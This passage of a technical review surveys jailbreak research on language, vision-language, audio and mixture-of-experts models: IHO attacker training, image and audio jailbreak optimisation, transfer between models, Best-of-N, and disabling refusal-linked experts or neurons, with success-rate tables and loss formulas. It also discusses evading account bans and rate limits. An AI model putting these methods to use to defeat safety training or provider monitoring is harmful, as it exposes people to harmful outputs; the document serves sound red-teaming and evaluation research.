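Here π is the probability the attacker now assigns to a prompt, π₀ is the probability it assigned before training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the attacker may move from its original probabilities. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the expression is about 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the good prompt twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the expression falls to about 0.22. The improved attacker then writes a new batch of prompts, and the process repeats.

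IHO can reuse pairs, so it needs fewer queries than reinforcement learning. It still needs some high-scoring prompts, but it trains on many requests together, so successes on easy requests can help the attacker with harder ones.

Limbach and colleagues trained IHO on 60 requests and tested it on 40 others. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on those 40, in percent. An attack counts as successful if any of 512 answers to the request scores at least 0.8. Resampling sends random variations of the request and also works with images and audio.

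| Target | GCG | PAIR | Resampling | Jailbreak-R1 | IHO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82 | 85 | 60 | 88 | 97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with a filter | Not applicable | 23 | 12 | 55 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60 | 40 | 72 | 68 | 80 |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 0 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 72 |
| The same with a filter | Not applicable | 0 | 7 | 10 | 57 |

IHO's advantage is largest on the hardened models. But IHO had already queried each target while training on the other 60 requests, and the 512 answers don't include those queries. GCG, PAIR and resampling had no such training.

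The team also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model, through an API with an undisclosed filter. With 128 attempts per request, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 22.5% of requests and the untrained version of IHO's attacker on 27.5%. IHO succeeded on 85.0% after training on GLM itself and 92.5% after training on Qwen 2.5 32B. The team suggests that training on Qwen worked better because Qwen complied more often, which gave the attacker more successes to learn from. However, IHO transferred poorly between models that differed greatly in how well they resisted attack.

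A success rate over this many attempts is very sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers, a request has a 99.4% chance of at least one false success in 512 attempts. IHO also trains on the judge's scores, so it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. To check, one member of the team labelled a sample of the answers the judge had passed, without knowing which attack had produced them. The automated judge had overstated the ASR by up to 213%. IHO still had a clear lead after correction, but the correction depends on one person's labels.

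Limbach and colleagues also propose a measure that averages the success rate over every number of attempts and every threshold. If four answers all score 0.49, the ASR with a threshold of 0.5 is zero, while the new measure is 0.49. If one answer scores 0.51 and the other three score zero, the ASR rises to 100%, but the new measure falls to 0.32. They used this measure to develop IHO, though their main results use the ASR with a threshold of 0.8.

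### Query limits, bans and monitoring

Studies of black-box attacks often count queries but not the effort of sending them. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power because they are testing whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes. An attacker on a live service also has to avoid detection.

OpenAI suspended the IHO team's account during early experiments, although the team had a grant of research access for this kind of testing. For similar reasons, the team chose not to attack Anthropic's models. Their results therefore don't show how well IHO would work on either company's models.

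Even a small risk of suspension per query becomes large over a long attack. If each query has a 0.1% chance of getting the account suspended, an attacker has a 98% chance of completing 20 queries, a 45% chance of completing 800, and practically no chance of completing the 99,200 attempts that trained one RL-Hammer attacker. A rate limit of 1,000 queries a day would stretch those attempts over more than three months. The actual risk of suspension depends on what the queries look like, and attackers can open new accounts or do most of their training on an open model. Some attacks are also hard to detect. *Fun-tuning*, for example, reports that its fine-tuning jobs were indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

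Someone who plants prompt injections may get no feedback. AutoInject requires feedback on whether the agent carried out the injected action, and the search by Nasr and colleagues uses the agent's responses, which normally go to the victim. Attackers can practise on their own copy of the product, but they have to guess the victim's request and settings. Failed attempts can also alert the victim. During the *Fun-tuning* experiments, Gemini's output sometimes included a warning that a comment in the code was an attempt to override the answer.

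## Multimodal models

A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images as well as text and answers in text. An attacker who has the weights can usually jailbreak one more easily with an image than with a text prompt, because pixel values, unlike tokens, can be changed gradually. These images have mostly transferred to other models less well than GCG's suffixes. Many of them always jailbreak the surrogate they were optimized on but have almost no effect on any other model.

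### From image to answer

Most open VLMs consist of three networks. The vision encoder divides a picture into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. The connector, usually a small network, converts each list into the form of a token embedding. The language model then reads the converted patches together with the user's text. Developers often train a connector to join an existing language model to an existing encoder, such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions.

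If v is the encoder, c the connector, x the image and q the user's text, the loss for a chosen response y is

loss = −log p(y | c(v(x)), q)

Every step from the input image to the loss is differentiable, so an attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. The embeddings that the model produces from image patches don't have to match any token in the vocabulary. Any user can submit an image, which isn't true of optimised text embeddings.

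In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) call these models adapter-based and distinguish them from fusion models, which turn images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and process those tokens like words.

### Images and audio as discrete tokens

A fusion model's image tokeniser also begins with an encoder, but then replaces each list of numbers from the encoder with the nearest entry in a codebook. As with rounding, a small change to those numbers usually leaves the token unchanged, so the gradient through this step is zero.

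An attacker can avoid the codebook by aiming at the numbers that go into it. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, look for the small change δ that moves the encoder's outputs h as far as possible from where they started:

maximise over δ: Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖²

The attacker needs the weights of the tokeniser's encoder but not the codebook or the language model, which may be 10 to 100 times larger than the tokeniser. On three image classifiers, attacking only the encoder was often nearly as damaging as attacking the whole system, and it fell behind mainly when the allowed changes to the image were very small. The attacker can also make a language model produce a chosen caption by altering an image so that its tokens imitate those of another picture.

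The codebook gave little protection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the straight-through estimate to get past it, cutting the accuracy of FuseLIP, a model that embeds images and text together, from 93.6% to 2.6% on a standard image test. This attack changed each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255. When changes of up to 4 levels were allowed, accuracy fell to zero. Retraining the encoder to give consistent outputs for attacked images raised accuracy under the 4-level attack to 48.8% but lowered accuracy on normal images to 89.6%.

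Rando and colleagues used a smooth substitute in jailbreak attacks on Chameleon, a fusion model from Meta. They trained a small network, which they call a tokeniser shortcut, to imitate the codebook step. One version outputs embeddings directly. The other outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the model receives the corresponding blend of tokens. The table gives the ASR in percent on 80 harmful requests to the Chameleon model with 7 billion weights, with a separate attack for each request.

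| Attack | With the shortcut in place | With the real tokeniser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Image, token-probability shortcut | 71.3 | 47.5 |
| GCG text | Not applicable | 63.8 |

Rando and colleagues conclude that images outperform text and need less than half the computation, but their comparison uses the altered model. GCG's text never passes through the image tokeniser, so its 63.8% success rate applies to the real model, where it outperforms both kinds of image. The embedding shortcut probably failed on the real model because it let the attack use embeddings that no real token has.

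The token-probability shortcut also masked gradients. It put nearly all the probability on one token at each position, so the gradients for the other tokens nearly vanished. Spreading the probabilities more evenly, with the shortcut still in place, raised the attack success rate from 12.9% to 71.3%.

Some audio models have a similar codebook. SpeechGPT, for instance, assigns each short frame of sound to the nearest of a fixed set of cluster centres. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) first searches for a sequence of audio tokens that makes the desired response likely, then adjusts the waveform until each frame's features lie closer to the centre for its chosen token than to any other. This second step has a usable gradient because it stops just before the assignment to a centre.

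The choice of target response also matters, because SpeechGPT tends to repeat a spoken question before answering it, while Qwen2-Audio answers directly. Kang and colleagues therefore ask the model a harmless version of each request and use the form of its answer for the target. They report an average attack success rate 40% higher than for text attacks read aloud by a speech synthesiser. The comparison is weak for GCG, because its gibberish is unlikely to reach the model as the same tokens after synthesis.

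In other audio models, the gradient reaches the waveform directly. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) traces this gradient on Qwen3-Omni, where an average clip has 60 audio tokens, each corresponding to a short stretch of the recording. The attack can concentrate on a few of these tokens.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

The main evidence that jailbreak images transfer poorly comes from *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024). The team used more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 that they built. Most of the models came from Prismatic, a collection that combines different encoders, language models and training data, so the team could vary one component at a time.

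Each attack optimised a single image, with no constraint on its appearance, to make harmful answers likely across a set of harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored the model's answers to other requests for harmfulness and usefulness.

They attacked 30 of the VLMs individually. Every attack succeeded on its own model in fewer than 500 gradient steps, and safety training of the underlying language model didn't noticeably slow the attack. But none of the attack images transferred to another model, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. This was true for every starting image and all three sets of requests the team trained on.

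The team then built three ensembles of eight VLMs and optimised one image against each ensemble. Each image broke all eight models in its ensemble and none outside it. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one, which suggests the ensemble hardly narrowed the search.

Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between models that were nearly identical. The table gives approximate scores from Claude 3 Opus. The score on the attacked model itself was about 87.5%.

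| Target | Without the attack | With the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same starting weights, extra training data | 15% | 40–60% |
| Same model after three passes through its training data instead of one | 30% | 40% |
| Same starting weights, but two-stage training | – | No transfer |

As training continued past the attacked version of the model, the image gradually lost its effect. Further training can therefore make an image ineffective even if the model's developer does nothing to block it.

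In two-stage training, the developer trains the connector alone before training it together with the language model. One-stage training trains both together from the start. The two methods start from identical weights, but the connectors already differ by the time the language model begins to change. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a strong hint that the connector determines whether an image transfers.

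Larger ensembles helped when all the models resembled the target. Images optimised on eight models closely related to the target scored near the maximum on it, except when the target was the two-stage model. Few attackers have eight near-copies of a commercial model, but someone attacking a private fine-tune of an open VLM might be able to make them.

Attack images from Chameleon transferred poorly too. Rando and colleagues tried images from the 7-billion-weight model on the 30-billion-weight version, and none succeeded. On LLaVA 1.6, an adapter-based VLM, the images raised the ASR only from 8.8% to 10.0%, while the best GCG suffix reached 41.3%. Images from the embedding shortcut had already failed on the real Chameleon 7B, so only the token-probability images provide much evidence about transfer. The larger Chameleon also refused 98.8% of requests without an attack, which makes it a difficult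 target for any method.

Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open whether transferable image jailbreaks exist. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks and thought that optimising the images differently might have changed the results.

### Why the images might fail

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible versions. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. With so many solutions available, a search can easily end on one that exploits quirks of the surrogate, and even using eight surrogates may not rule out enough of those solutions.

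This can't be the full explanation, because attackers also have enormous freedom in designing adversarial images for image classifiers, and those images often transfer. As with text suffixes, transfer depends on the share of successful images that also work on the target, not on the total number of successful images.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that whether an attack transfers between models depends on where it acts. Models trained for similar purposes respond similarly to the same input data, so a change to the data can affect them all. But each model represents that data internally in its own format, so a change designed for one model's internal representations may not work on another's.

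Suppose two models each store two numbers, a and b, and output a. The first stores them as (a, b) and reads the first position, while the second stores them as (b, a) and reads the second position. The models give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects their outputs equally. If an attacker instead adds 1 to the number stored in the first position, the first model's output rises by 1 and the second model's doesn't change.

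Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. One model outputs w · φ, where φ is its list of H stored numbers and w gives the weight on each. The other computes the same function, but its stored numbers are a random rotation of φ. If the attacker adds the change that most affects the first model,

effect on the second model ÷ effect on the first = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. The average size of this ratio is about √(2 ÷ πH). With 4,096 stored numbers, it is about 1.2%, and half the time the change pushes the second model in the wrong direction.

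Their experiments mostly agree. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to pixels transferred between the classifiers, but changes to hidden layers mostly didn't. They also optimised soft prompts, which are embeddings fed directly into a language model. These rarely worked on independently developed models but often transferred among 13 fine-tuned versions of one small Llama model, whose stored numbers, treated as vectors, pointed in almost the same directions.

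This comparison supports the explanation based on internal formats over the one based on how many values the attacker can adjust. A soft prompt has the same number of adjustable values whichever model receives it, so that number can't explain why related models shared the weakness and unrelated ones didn't. However, success also varied a lot between repeated runs, even on the attacked model.

An image attack is less obviously an attack on a model's internal format, because every VLM receives the same pixels. Gupta and colleagues argue that an adapter-based VLM's real input data is text, and that the encoder and connector in effect insert an image into the language model's internal state. They found that connectors in different VLMs converted the same images into very different numbers. When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the converted patches directly, the attacks transferred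 between models. An outsider can't do this to a commercial product, but the result suggests that the connector is the obstacle to transfer.

They also ran GCG on pairs of Prismatic models, with no image in the input. Some suffixes succeeded on 100% of requests to a model outside the pair, while others had no effect. Transfer seemed stronger between models with the same language model. The theory covers only models that compute the same function in rotated formats, and the VLM experiments cover only adapter-based models.

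### UltraBreak

Restricting the image should improve transfer if too much freedom is part of the problem. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UltraBreak, an attack based on this principle. UltraBreak randomly rotates, resizes and moves the image at each step, so the search can't rely on exact pixel positions. It also penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The finished images contain shapes that look like letters, and the paper suggests that many VLMs respond to these shapes because they all learned to read text in pictures.

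These restrictions make the usual loss, which rewards only one exact wording, harder to minimise. UltraBreak instead compares meanings:

loss = average over positions t of [1 − cos(μₜ, eₜ)]

Here μₜ is the average of all token embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities at position t. The target eₜ is a weighted average of the embeddings of the desired answer's tokens from position t onwards. If the model shifts probability from a refusal to a synonym of the desired word, this loss can fall even though the desired word becomes no more likely.

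Cui and colleagues optimised one image on a single surrogate model, Qwen2-VL 7B, and used that image for every request. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on other models.

| Requests and targets | No attack | UltraBreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafeBench, five open models | 40.57 | 71.05 |
| AdvBench, five open models | 5.96 | 52.19 |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35.10 | 58.50 |
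| Mixed set, three closed models | 20.00 | 32.26 |

UltraBreak also adds an instruction to the user's text telling the model how to begin its answer. The team's tests without the image show how much of the success comes from this text. The figures below are for AdvBench.

| Target | No attack | Text only | Text and image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.92 | 10.38 | 71.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.00 | 0.38 | 35.77 |
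| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 21.35 | 91.15 | 92.88 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2.12 | 2.12 | 30.00 |

On LLaVA, the text accounted for almost all of the attack's success. On the other three models, the image made a large difference, so this is real transfer of the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find. The restrictions seem important for transfer. Without them, the attack success rate on SafeBench rose from 81.59% to 89.84% on the surrogate but fell from 71.83% to 51.99% on these four targets. Without the meaning-based loss, the average on the four targets was 55.80%.

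Many of the answers counted as successes may not be very useful to an attacker. The average StrongREJECT score, which is higher for specific and convincing answers, was 0.79 out of 1 on LLaVA but only 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 on GLM. Attacks also tended to transfer less well to larger targets, though larger surrogates improved transfer.

The evidence on closed models is much weaker. Cui and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, none of which was its developer's strongest model. The ASR rose from 26% to 38.78% on GPT, from 28% to 42% on Gemini and from 6% to 16% on Claude. They left out the most harmful requests, partly to avoid a ban. They also reported no text-only test for these models, so some or all of the 12-point average gain could come from the added instruction.

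### Making closed models misdescribe an image

Other recent papers report much higher transfer to closed models, but they measure something different. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) slightly change a picture so that a model describes it as if it were a second, unrelated picture. For example, a VLM might describe a bus when shown a photograph that still looks like a dog to a person. The attack doesn't have to overcome a refusal, because the user asks only for a description.

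The attack makes the source resemble the target inside several open encoders at once. If fₘ(x) is encoder m's description of image x, it solves

minimise over δ: Σₘ distance(fₘ(source + δ), fₘ(target))

with no colour value changing by more than 16 levels out of 255. Jia and colleagues used five surrogates, including three versions of CLIP. The attack matches the overall content of the two pictures and also groups of patches within them, and it varies brightness and colour during the search so that the result doesn't depend on one encoder's habits.

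The team tested the attack on 1,000 pairs of source and target images. An attempt succeeded if GPT-4o gave the model's descriptions of the altered source and the target a similarity score of at least 0.5. The attack success rate averaged 75.0% across six closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026, the team tested five newer models, and the average was 66.7%, with 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

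The team chose some of the attack's settings by testing them on the first six models, so the result on the newer models is probably a better guide to how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar system. The attack also still worked against some simple defences. In a smaller test, the average ASR was 85.5% with no defence, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 58.7% after DISCO, a network designed to remove adversarial changes.

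Earlier attacks have become less effective. The title of the 2025 M-Attack paper claimed a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but the attack averaged 34.8% when Jia and colleagues ran it on the six closed models. Their previous method, from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025), averaged 39.7%. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also addresses this problem, using 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures on 15 models.

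The difference in goals may explain much of the disagreement with Schaeffer and colleagues. Any competent encoder has to recognise a bus, so changes that add bus features to one encoder's representation of an image may do the same in another. A jailbreak image has to stop a language model from refusing, and no common visual content has that effect on every VLM. The attacker must find a pattern that works on the surrogate, but another model's connector may turn that pattern into something harmless.

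*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) provides some evidence that shared encoders matter. Its attack alters pictures to make a shopping agent ignore price limits. The ASR was 82% on a CLIP encoder but 39% to 52% on three other encoders. Using two surrogates instead of one raised the ASR on GPT-4o from about 15% to 41%, and adding two more raised it only to 45%. These figures are preliminary, but they contrast with the results for ensembles of jailbroken VLMs, where going from one surrogate to eight made no difference.

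This explanation has not been fully tested, because none of these papers tries both goals with the same surrogates and targets. The papers also differ in how much they let the picture change and how they judge success, and a description that merely shares the target's subject is easier to get than a detailed harmful answer.

### Written pictures and repeated sampling

An attacker without internal access can also put words in a picture. In FigStep, the picture shows a list with its entries missing, and the user asks the model to fill them in. The harmful part of the request is in the picture, so the typed text looks harmless. The attack requires no gradients, surrogate model or search, but each request needs its own picture.

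Cui and colleagues compared FigStep with UltraBreak on SafeBench. FigStep averaged 66.54% on the five open targets, slightly less than UltraBreak's 71.05%. FigStep did better on Kimi-VL (73.02% against 67.94%) and GLM-4.1V (88.25% against 66.03%). On LLaVA, it scored 47.94%, while the same requests scored 80.32% with no attack, so putting a request in a picture can also make a weakly defended model less likely to comply. The main advantage of UltraBreak's use of gradients was that it produced a single image that works on many requests.

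Best-of-N, which Hughes, Price and colleagues published in 2024, relies on repetition instead. The attacker makes random changes to a request, sends each version to the model and stops when one succeeds. The changes might affect capital letters or spelling in text, the font or colours in pictures of text, and the speed or pitch in audio. The attacker doesn't need to learn anything from a refusal, so the method works with text-only access to any kind of model.

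The attack success rate (ASR) can keep rising over many tries because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the requests have a 1% chance of success per try and the other half 0.01%. After 512 tries, the attacker has succeeded on about 99% of the easier requests and 5% of the harder ones, for an ASR of 52%. After 10,000 tries, nearly 20 times as many, the figures are about 100% and 63%, for an ASR of 82%.

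Later tests suggest that the success of this kind of attack depends heavily on the defence. In the comparison by Limbach and colleagues, random variations of a request usually worked on Llama 3 8B but rarely did once the model had Circuit Breakers. Circuit Breakers can also protect against image attacks. On Chameleon, Rando and colleagues found that a version of the defence trained only on text attacks reduced the success rate of images made for each request from about 70% to below 4%, even with the shortcut in place.

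A search guided by the model's answers can need far fewer queries against speech models. When Kang and colleagues lacked a target's weights, they used a search like PAIR. A language model rewrote each request using role play and persuasion, and a speech synthesiser read the result aloud. They report near-perfect success on GPT-4o's speech interface in fewer than 30 queries per request. The search changed only the wording, so the result may reflect the model's response to persuasion more than any weakness specific to sound.

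## Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Developers can therefore add weights without a proportional increase in computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 30.5 billion weights but uses only 3.3 billion per token. In every MoE layer, a router scores the experts and selects which ones to run.

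The router is part of the model, so an attacker with white-box access can read its scores. But routing is a hard choice, so the gradient leaves out the experts that the router doesn't select. Xu, Belguith and colleagues (2026) argue in *RouteHijack* that this disrupts the gradient at each MoE layer and makes GCG unstable and ineffective on these models. The mathematics supports part of their argument, but GCG results on real MoE models, including their own, mostly suggest that these problems have other causes.

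### What the gradient misses

The router gives each expert i a score sᵢ, usually by multiplying the token's internal representation x by a grid of weights. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The router then selects the k experts with the highest scores. If T is the set of selected experts and fᵢ(x) is what expert i computes, the layer's output is

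output = sum over i in T of wᵢ × fᵢ(x)

where wᵢ is the expert's mixing weight. Some models use the probability pᵢ as the mixing weight. Others renormalise, which means they divide each pᵢ by the total for the selected experts so that the mixing weights add up to 1.

By the product rule, the gradient through the layer is

∂output/∂x = sum over i in T of [wᵢ × ∂fᵢ/∂x + fᵢ(x) × ∂wᵢ/∂x]

The first term describes how the selected experts' outputs change with the input, and the second describes how their mixing weights change. A backward pass can compute both. But the formula holds T fixed, so it omits the effect of an input change that makes the router select a different expert. The unselected experts never ran, so their outputs don't appear in the formula.

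Suppose a layer has three experts, selects only one, and uses pᵢ as the mixing weight. The table shows what happens when the second expert's score rises by 0.2.

| Expert | Output | Score | Probability | New score | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | +1 | 2.0 | 0.490 | 2.0 | 0.446 |
| Second | −1 | 1.9 | 0.444 | 2.1 | 0.493 |
| Third | Not run | 0 | 0.066 | 0 | 0.060 |

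At first, the router selects the first expert and the layer outputs 0.490 × 1 = 0.49. The slope of p₁ with respect to the second score is −p₁p₂, or about −0.217, so the gradient predicts that raising the second score by 0.2 will change the output by −0.217 × 0.2, or about −0.04. But the second expert now has the highest score, so the router selects it instead and the output becomes 0.493 × (−1) = −0.49. The true change is about −0.98, more than 20 times the prediction.

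The prediction has the right sign by coincidence, because the gradient reflects only the first expert's loss of influence. If the second expert's output had been +1, the gradient would still have predicted a fall of 0.04, but the true output would have risen very slightly.

Renormalising makes the problem worse when the router selects only one expert. The mixing weight is then p₁ ÷ p₁ = 1 whatever the scores are, so the router's part of the gradient is exactly zero. Switching experts still changes the output from +1 to −1. An attacker would have to rely on the gradient through the expert itself.

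If a router selects only one expert, a small change in the scores can replace the whole mixture. If it selects k experts, a small change first affects the lowest-scoring of them. That expert's mixing weight is at most 1 ÷ k, so with eight selected experts a switch replaces at most an eighth of the mixture. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. The layers that combine information from different tokens have no experts to choose between, so the gradient passes through them normally.

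GCG also measures the true loss for replacements from its shortlist, which includes the effect of any change in the experts the router selects. The router may therefore cause GCG to miss good replacements, but it can't make a bad one score well in the final comparison.

### GCG's results on MoE models

Two papers from May 2026, *RouteHijack* and *MISROUTER* (by Fei, He and colleagues), ran GCG on overlapping sets of open MoE models. Both used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that shares its name with the judge described earlier, and *MISROUTER* also used AdvBench. Both used a version of Llama Guard as their main judge. The table gives the ASR in percent, and a dash means that the team didn't test that model.

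| Model | Experts selected per token | GCG, AdvBench (Fei) | GCG, StrongREJECT (Fei) | GCG, StrongREJECT (Xu) | No attack (Xu) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 32 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 44.0 | 46.7 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 32.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60, plus 4 shared | 76.0 | 63.3 | 21.1 | 4.2 |
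| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 6 of 64, plus 2 shared | 48.0 | 53.3 | 78.6 | 19.8 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 8 of 64, plus 1 shared | – | – | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE | 8 of 64, plus 4 shared | – | – | 7.4 | 5.2 |

GCG's success rate averages 21.9% over the seven models that Xu, Belguith and colleagues tested. Every model in the table selects some experts and skips the rest, yet GCG's success ranges from zero to nearly 80%. Routing alone can't explain that range. If the main obstacle were large jumps in the output when a model switches experts, GCG should do worst on Phi-3.5 and Mixtral, which select only two experts. But Fei and colleagues found that it failed completely on Qwen3, which selects eight, and on GPT-OSS, which selects four. This is only a rough test, since a model with more experts may switch between them more often.

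Safety training is a more likely explanation for the zeros. Fei and colleagues also tried three methods that use prompts written or designed by people, with no gradient for a router to disrupt. These methods succeeded on 58% to 78% of requests to Mixtral, but on at most 3.3% of requests to GPT-OSS or Qwen3. Those two models resist harmful requests whether or not the attacker uses a gradient. GCG also did poorly on Hunyuan and Pangu, which date from mid-2025, as do GPT-OSS and Qwen3. The other four models are from 2023 and 2024.

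The search results in *RouteHijack* are further evidence that the gradient is not blocked. Over 500 steps, GCG's average loss fell to 4.5% of its starting value, while the attack success rate rose only from 7.2% to 21.9%. So the search was quite good at making the chosen opening more likely, but the attack failed later, when models wrote the opening and then refused or produced nonsense. GCG has the same problem on models without experts.

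A falling loss doesn't prove that the gradient is useful, because GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates. It then tests them directly, so it could make some progress even with a poor shortlist. However, the successful attacks in *Claudini* on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B clearly had a usable gradient, and OpenAI trained that model from GPT-OSS-20B, which has the same kind of router. The Safeguard model only classifies messages, so the result doesn't show how easily the same attacks would make GPT-OSS answer a harmful request.

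The two teams' results also differ on individual models. On StrongREJECT, GCG's success rate on Phi-3.5 was 46.7% in one study and 6.2% in the other, by Xu, Belguith and colleagues, but on Mixtral their rate was the higher one. They built a single suffix on 16 requests and tested 128 candidates per step, compared with 512 in the original GCG work. This weaker search could explain their low figure for Phi-3.5 but not their higher ones for Mixtral and DeepSeek. With this much variation between set-ups, an average of 21.9% is weak evidence about MoE models in general.

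### Comparing dense and MoE models

Routing might still make a model somewhat harder to attack. A fair test would compare an MoE model with a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, and keep everything else the same.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) trained a dense image classifier and an MoE one with the same basic design and training data. In the MoE model, every second feed-forward layer had 32 experts, and the router selected two for each image patch. They attacked both models with 40 gradient steps, using a range of limits on how far each pixel could change.

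The MoE model made fewer errors than the dense model over a wide range of these limits. It was already slightly more accurate before any attack, with an error rate of 17.8% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, compared with 19.3% for the dense model. It also made fewer errors when the team trained both models on attacked images and when they used a stronger attack with 100 steps.

The MoE model used 12.4 billion operations per image, about 39% more than the dense model's 8.9 billion. The team therefore also trained a larger dense model, which used 17.9 billion operations and was about as robust as the MoE model. The MoE design thus seems to provide more robustness for the same computation, though the comparison is based on a few models of one type.

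The attacks changed many of the router's choices. By a measure of how much the selected experts overlapped before and after the attack, the stronger attack changed up to about half of the selections in one layer. Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that this did little harm because experts that compete for the same patch often compute similar things. They derived a formula for this effect, using a smoothed model in which every expert runs. When two experts have equal probability, the router adds at most

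¼ × |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| × ‖r₁ − r₂‖

to the rate at which the output can change. Here r₁ and r₂ are the lists of weights the router uses to score the two experts. If the experts output +1 and −1, as in the earlier example, the difference between them is 2. If they output 1 and 0.9, the difference is 0.1, and the router's contribution is 20 times smaller.

The same reasoning applies to the gradient. If neighbouring experts give similar outputs, switching between them causes only a small jump, and the gradient misses little. But both attacks in the study followed the model's ordinary gradient, so their results don't rule out the possibility that routing hid some successful inputs. A gradient-free attack could help check for such masking.

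On the large pretraining dataset, adding experts improved robustness only up to about 16 experts. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all the models with more than two experts were about equally robust.

For language models, by contrast, *SAFEX* (2025) reports that jailbreaks reduced refusals more in an MoE model than in a nearly matched dense model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the MoE model, normally refused 93.6% of a set of harmful requests, and Qwen3-32B, a dense model from the same family, refused 92.6%. When the requests were rewritten as jailbreaks, the MoE model's refusal rate fell by 48.4 percentage points and the dense model's by 27.8.

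*SAFEX* presents this as evidence that MoE models are more fragile. However, the two models match only in their total number of weights. The MoE model uses about a tenth as many weights on each token as the dense one, which could affect how well it recognises a disguised request. The models may also have had different safety training. The rewritten requests didn't come from a gradient-based search on each model, so the comparison doesn't show whether routing hinders GCG. A better test would give a dense model and an MoE model the same training, including safety training, and then run equally long GCG searches on both.

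### How many experts does refusal depend on?

If a model's refusals depended on a few experts, an attacker could try to find an input that makes the router avoid them. *SAFEX* argues that refusals depend heavily on a small group of experts. It looked for experts that were often active on ordinary harmful requests but not on jailbreak versions of the same requests. It then prevented the router from selecting those experts and measured how often the model still refused.

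| Model | Experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

Disabling 12 of Qwen3's 6,144 experts, or 0.2%, removed nearly a quarter of its refusals. The choice of experts mattered. When *SAFEX* disabled 15 experts chosen by a simpler method, which didn't check whether they stayed active across different samples of requests, the refusal rate fell by only 7 percentage points. But even with the 12 experts disabled, Qwen3 still refused more than 70% of the requests, so most of its refusals didn't depend on them.

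Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) found in *GateBreaker* that the experts most active on harmful requests were also active on harmless ones, partly because training usually pushes the router to spread work evenly. They conclude that a dedicated "safety expert" may not exist and that many experts contribute to refusal.

Yet Wu and colleagues removed much of the safety behaviour by disabling a small number of neurons, the individual units inside an expert. They looked for neurons that responded more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Disabling an average of 2.6% of the neurons in each targeted layer raised the average ASR on eight models from 7.4% to 64.9%. On GPT-OSS-20B, which resisted GCG completely in Fei and colleagues' tests, the ASR rose from 1.6% to 80.2%.

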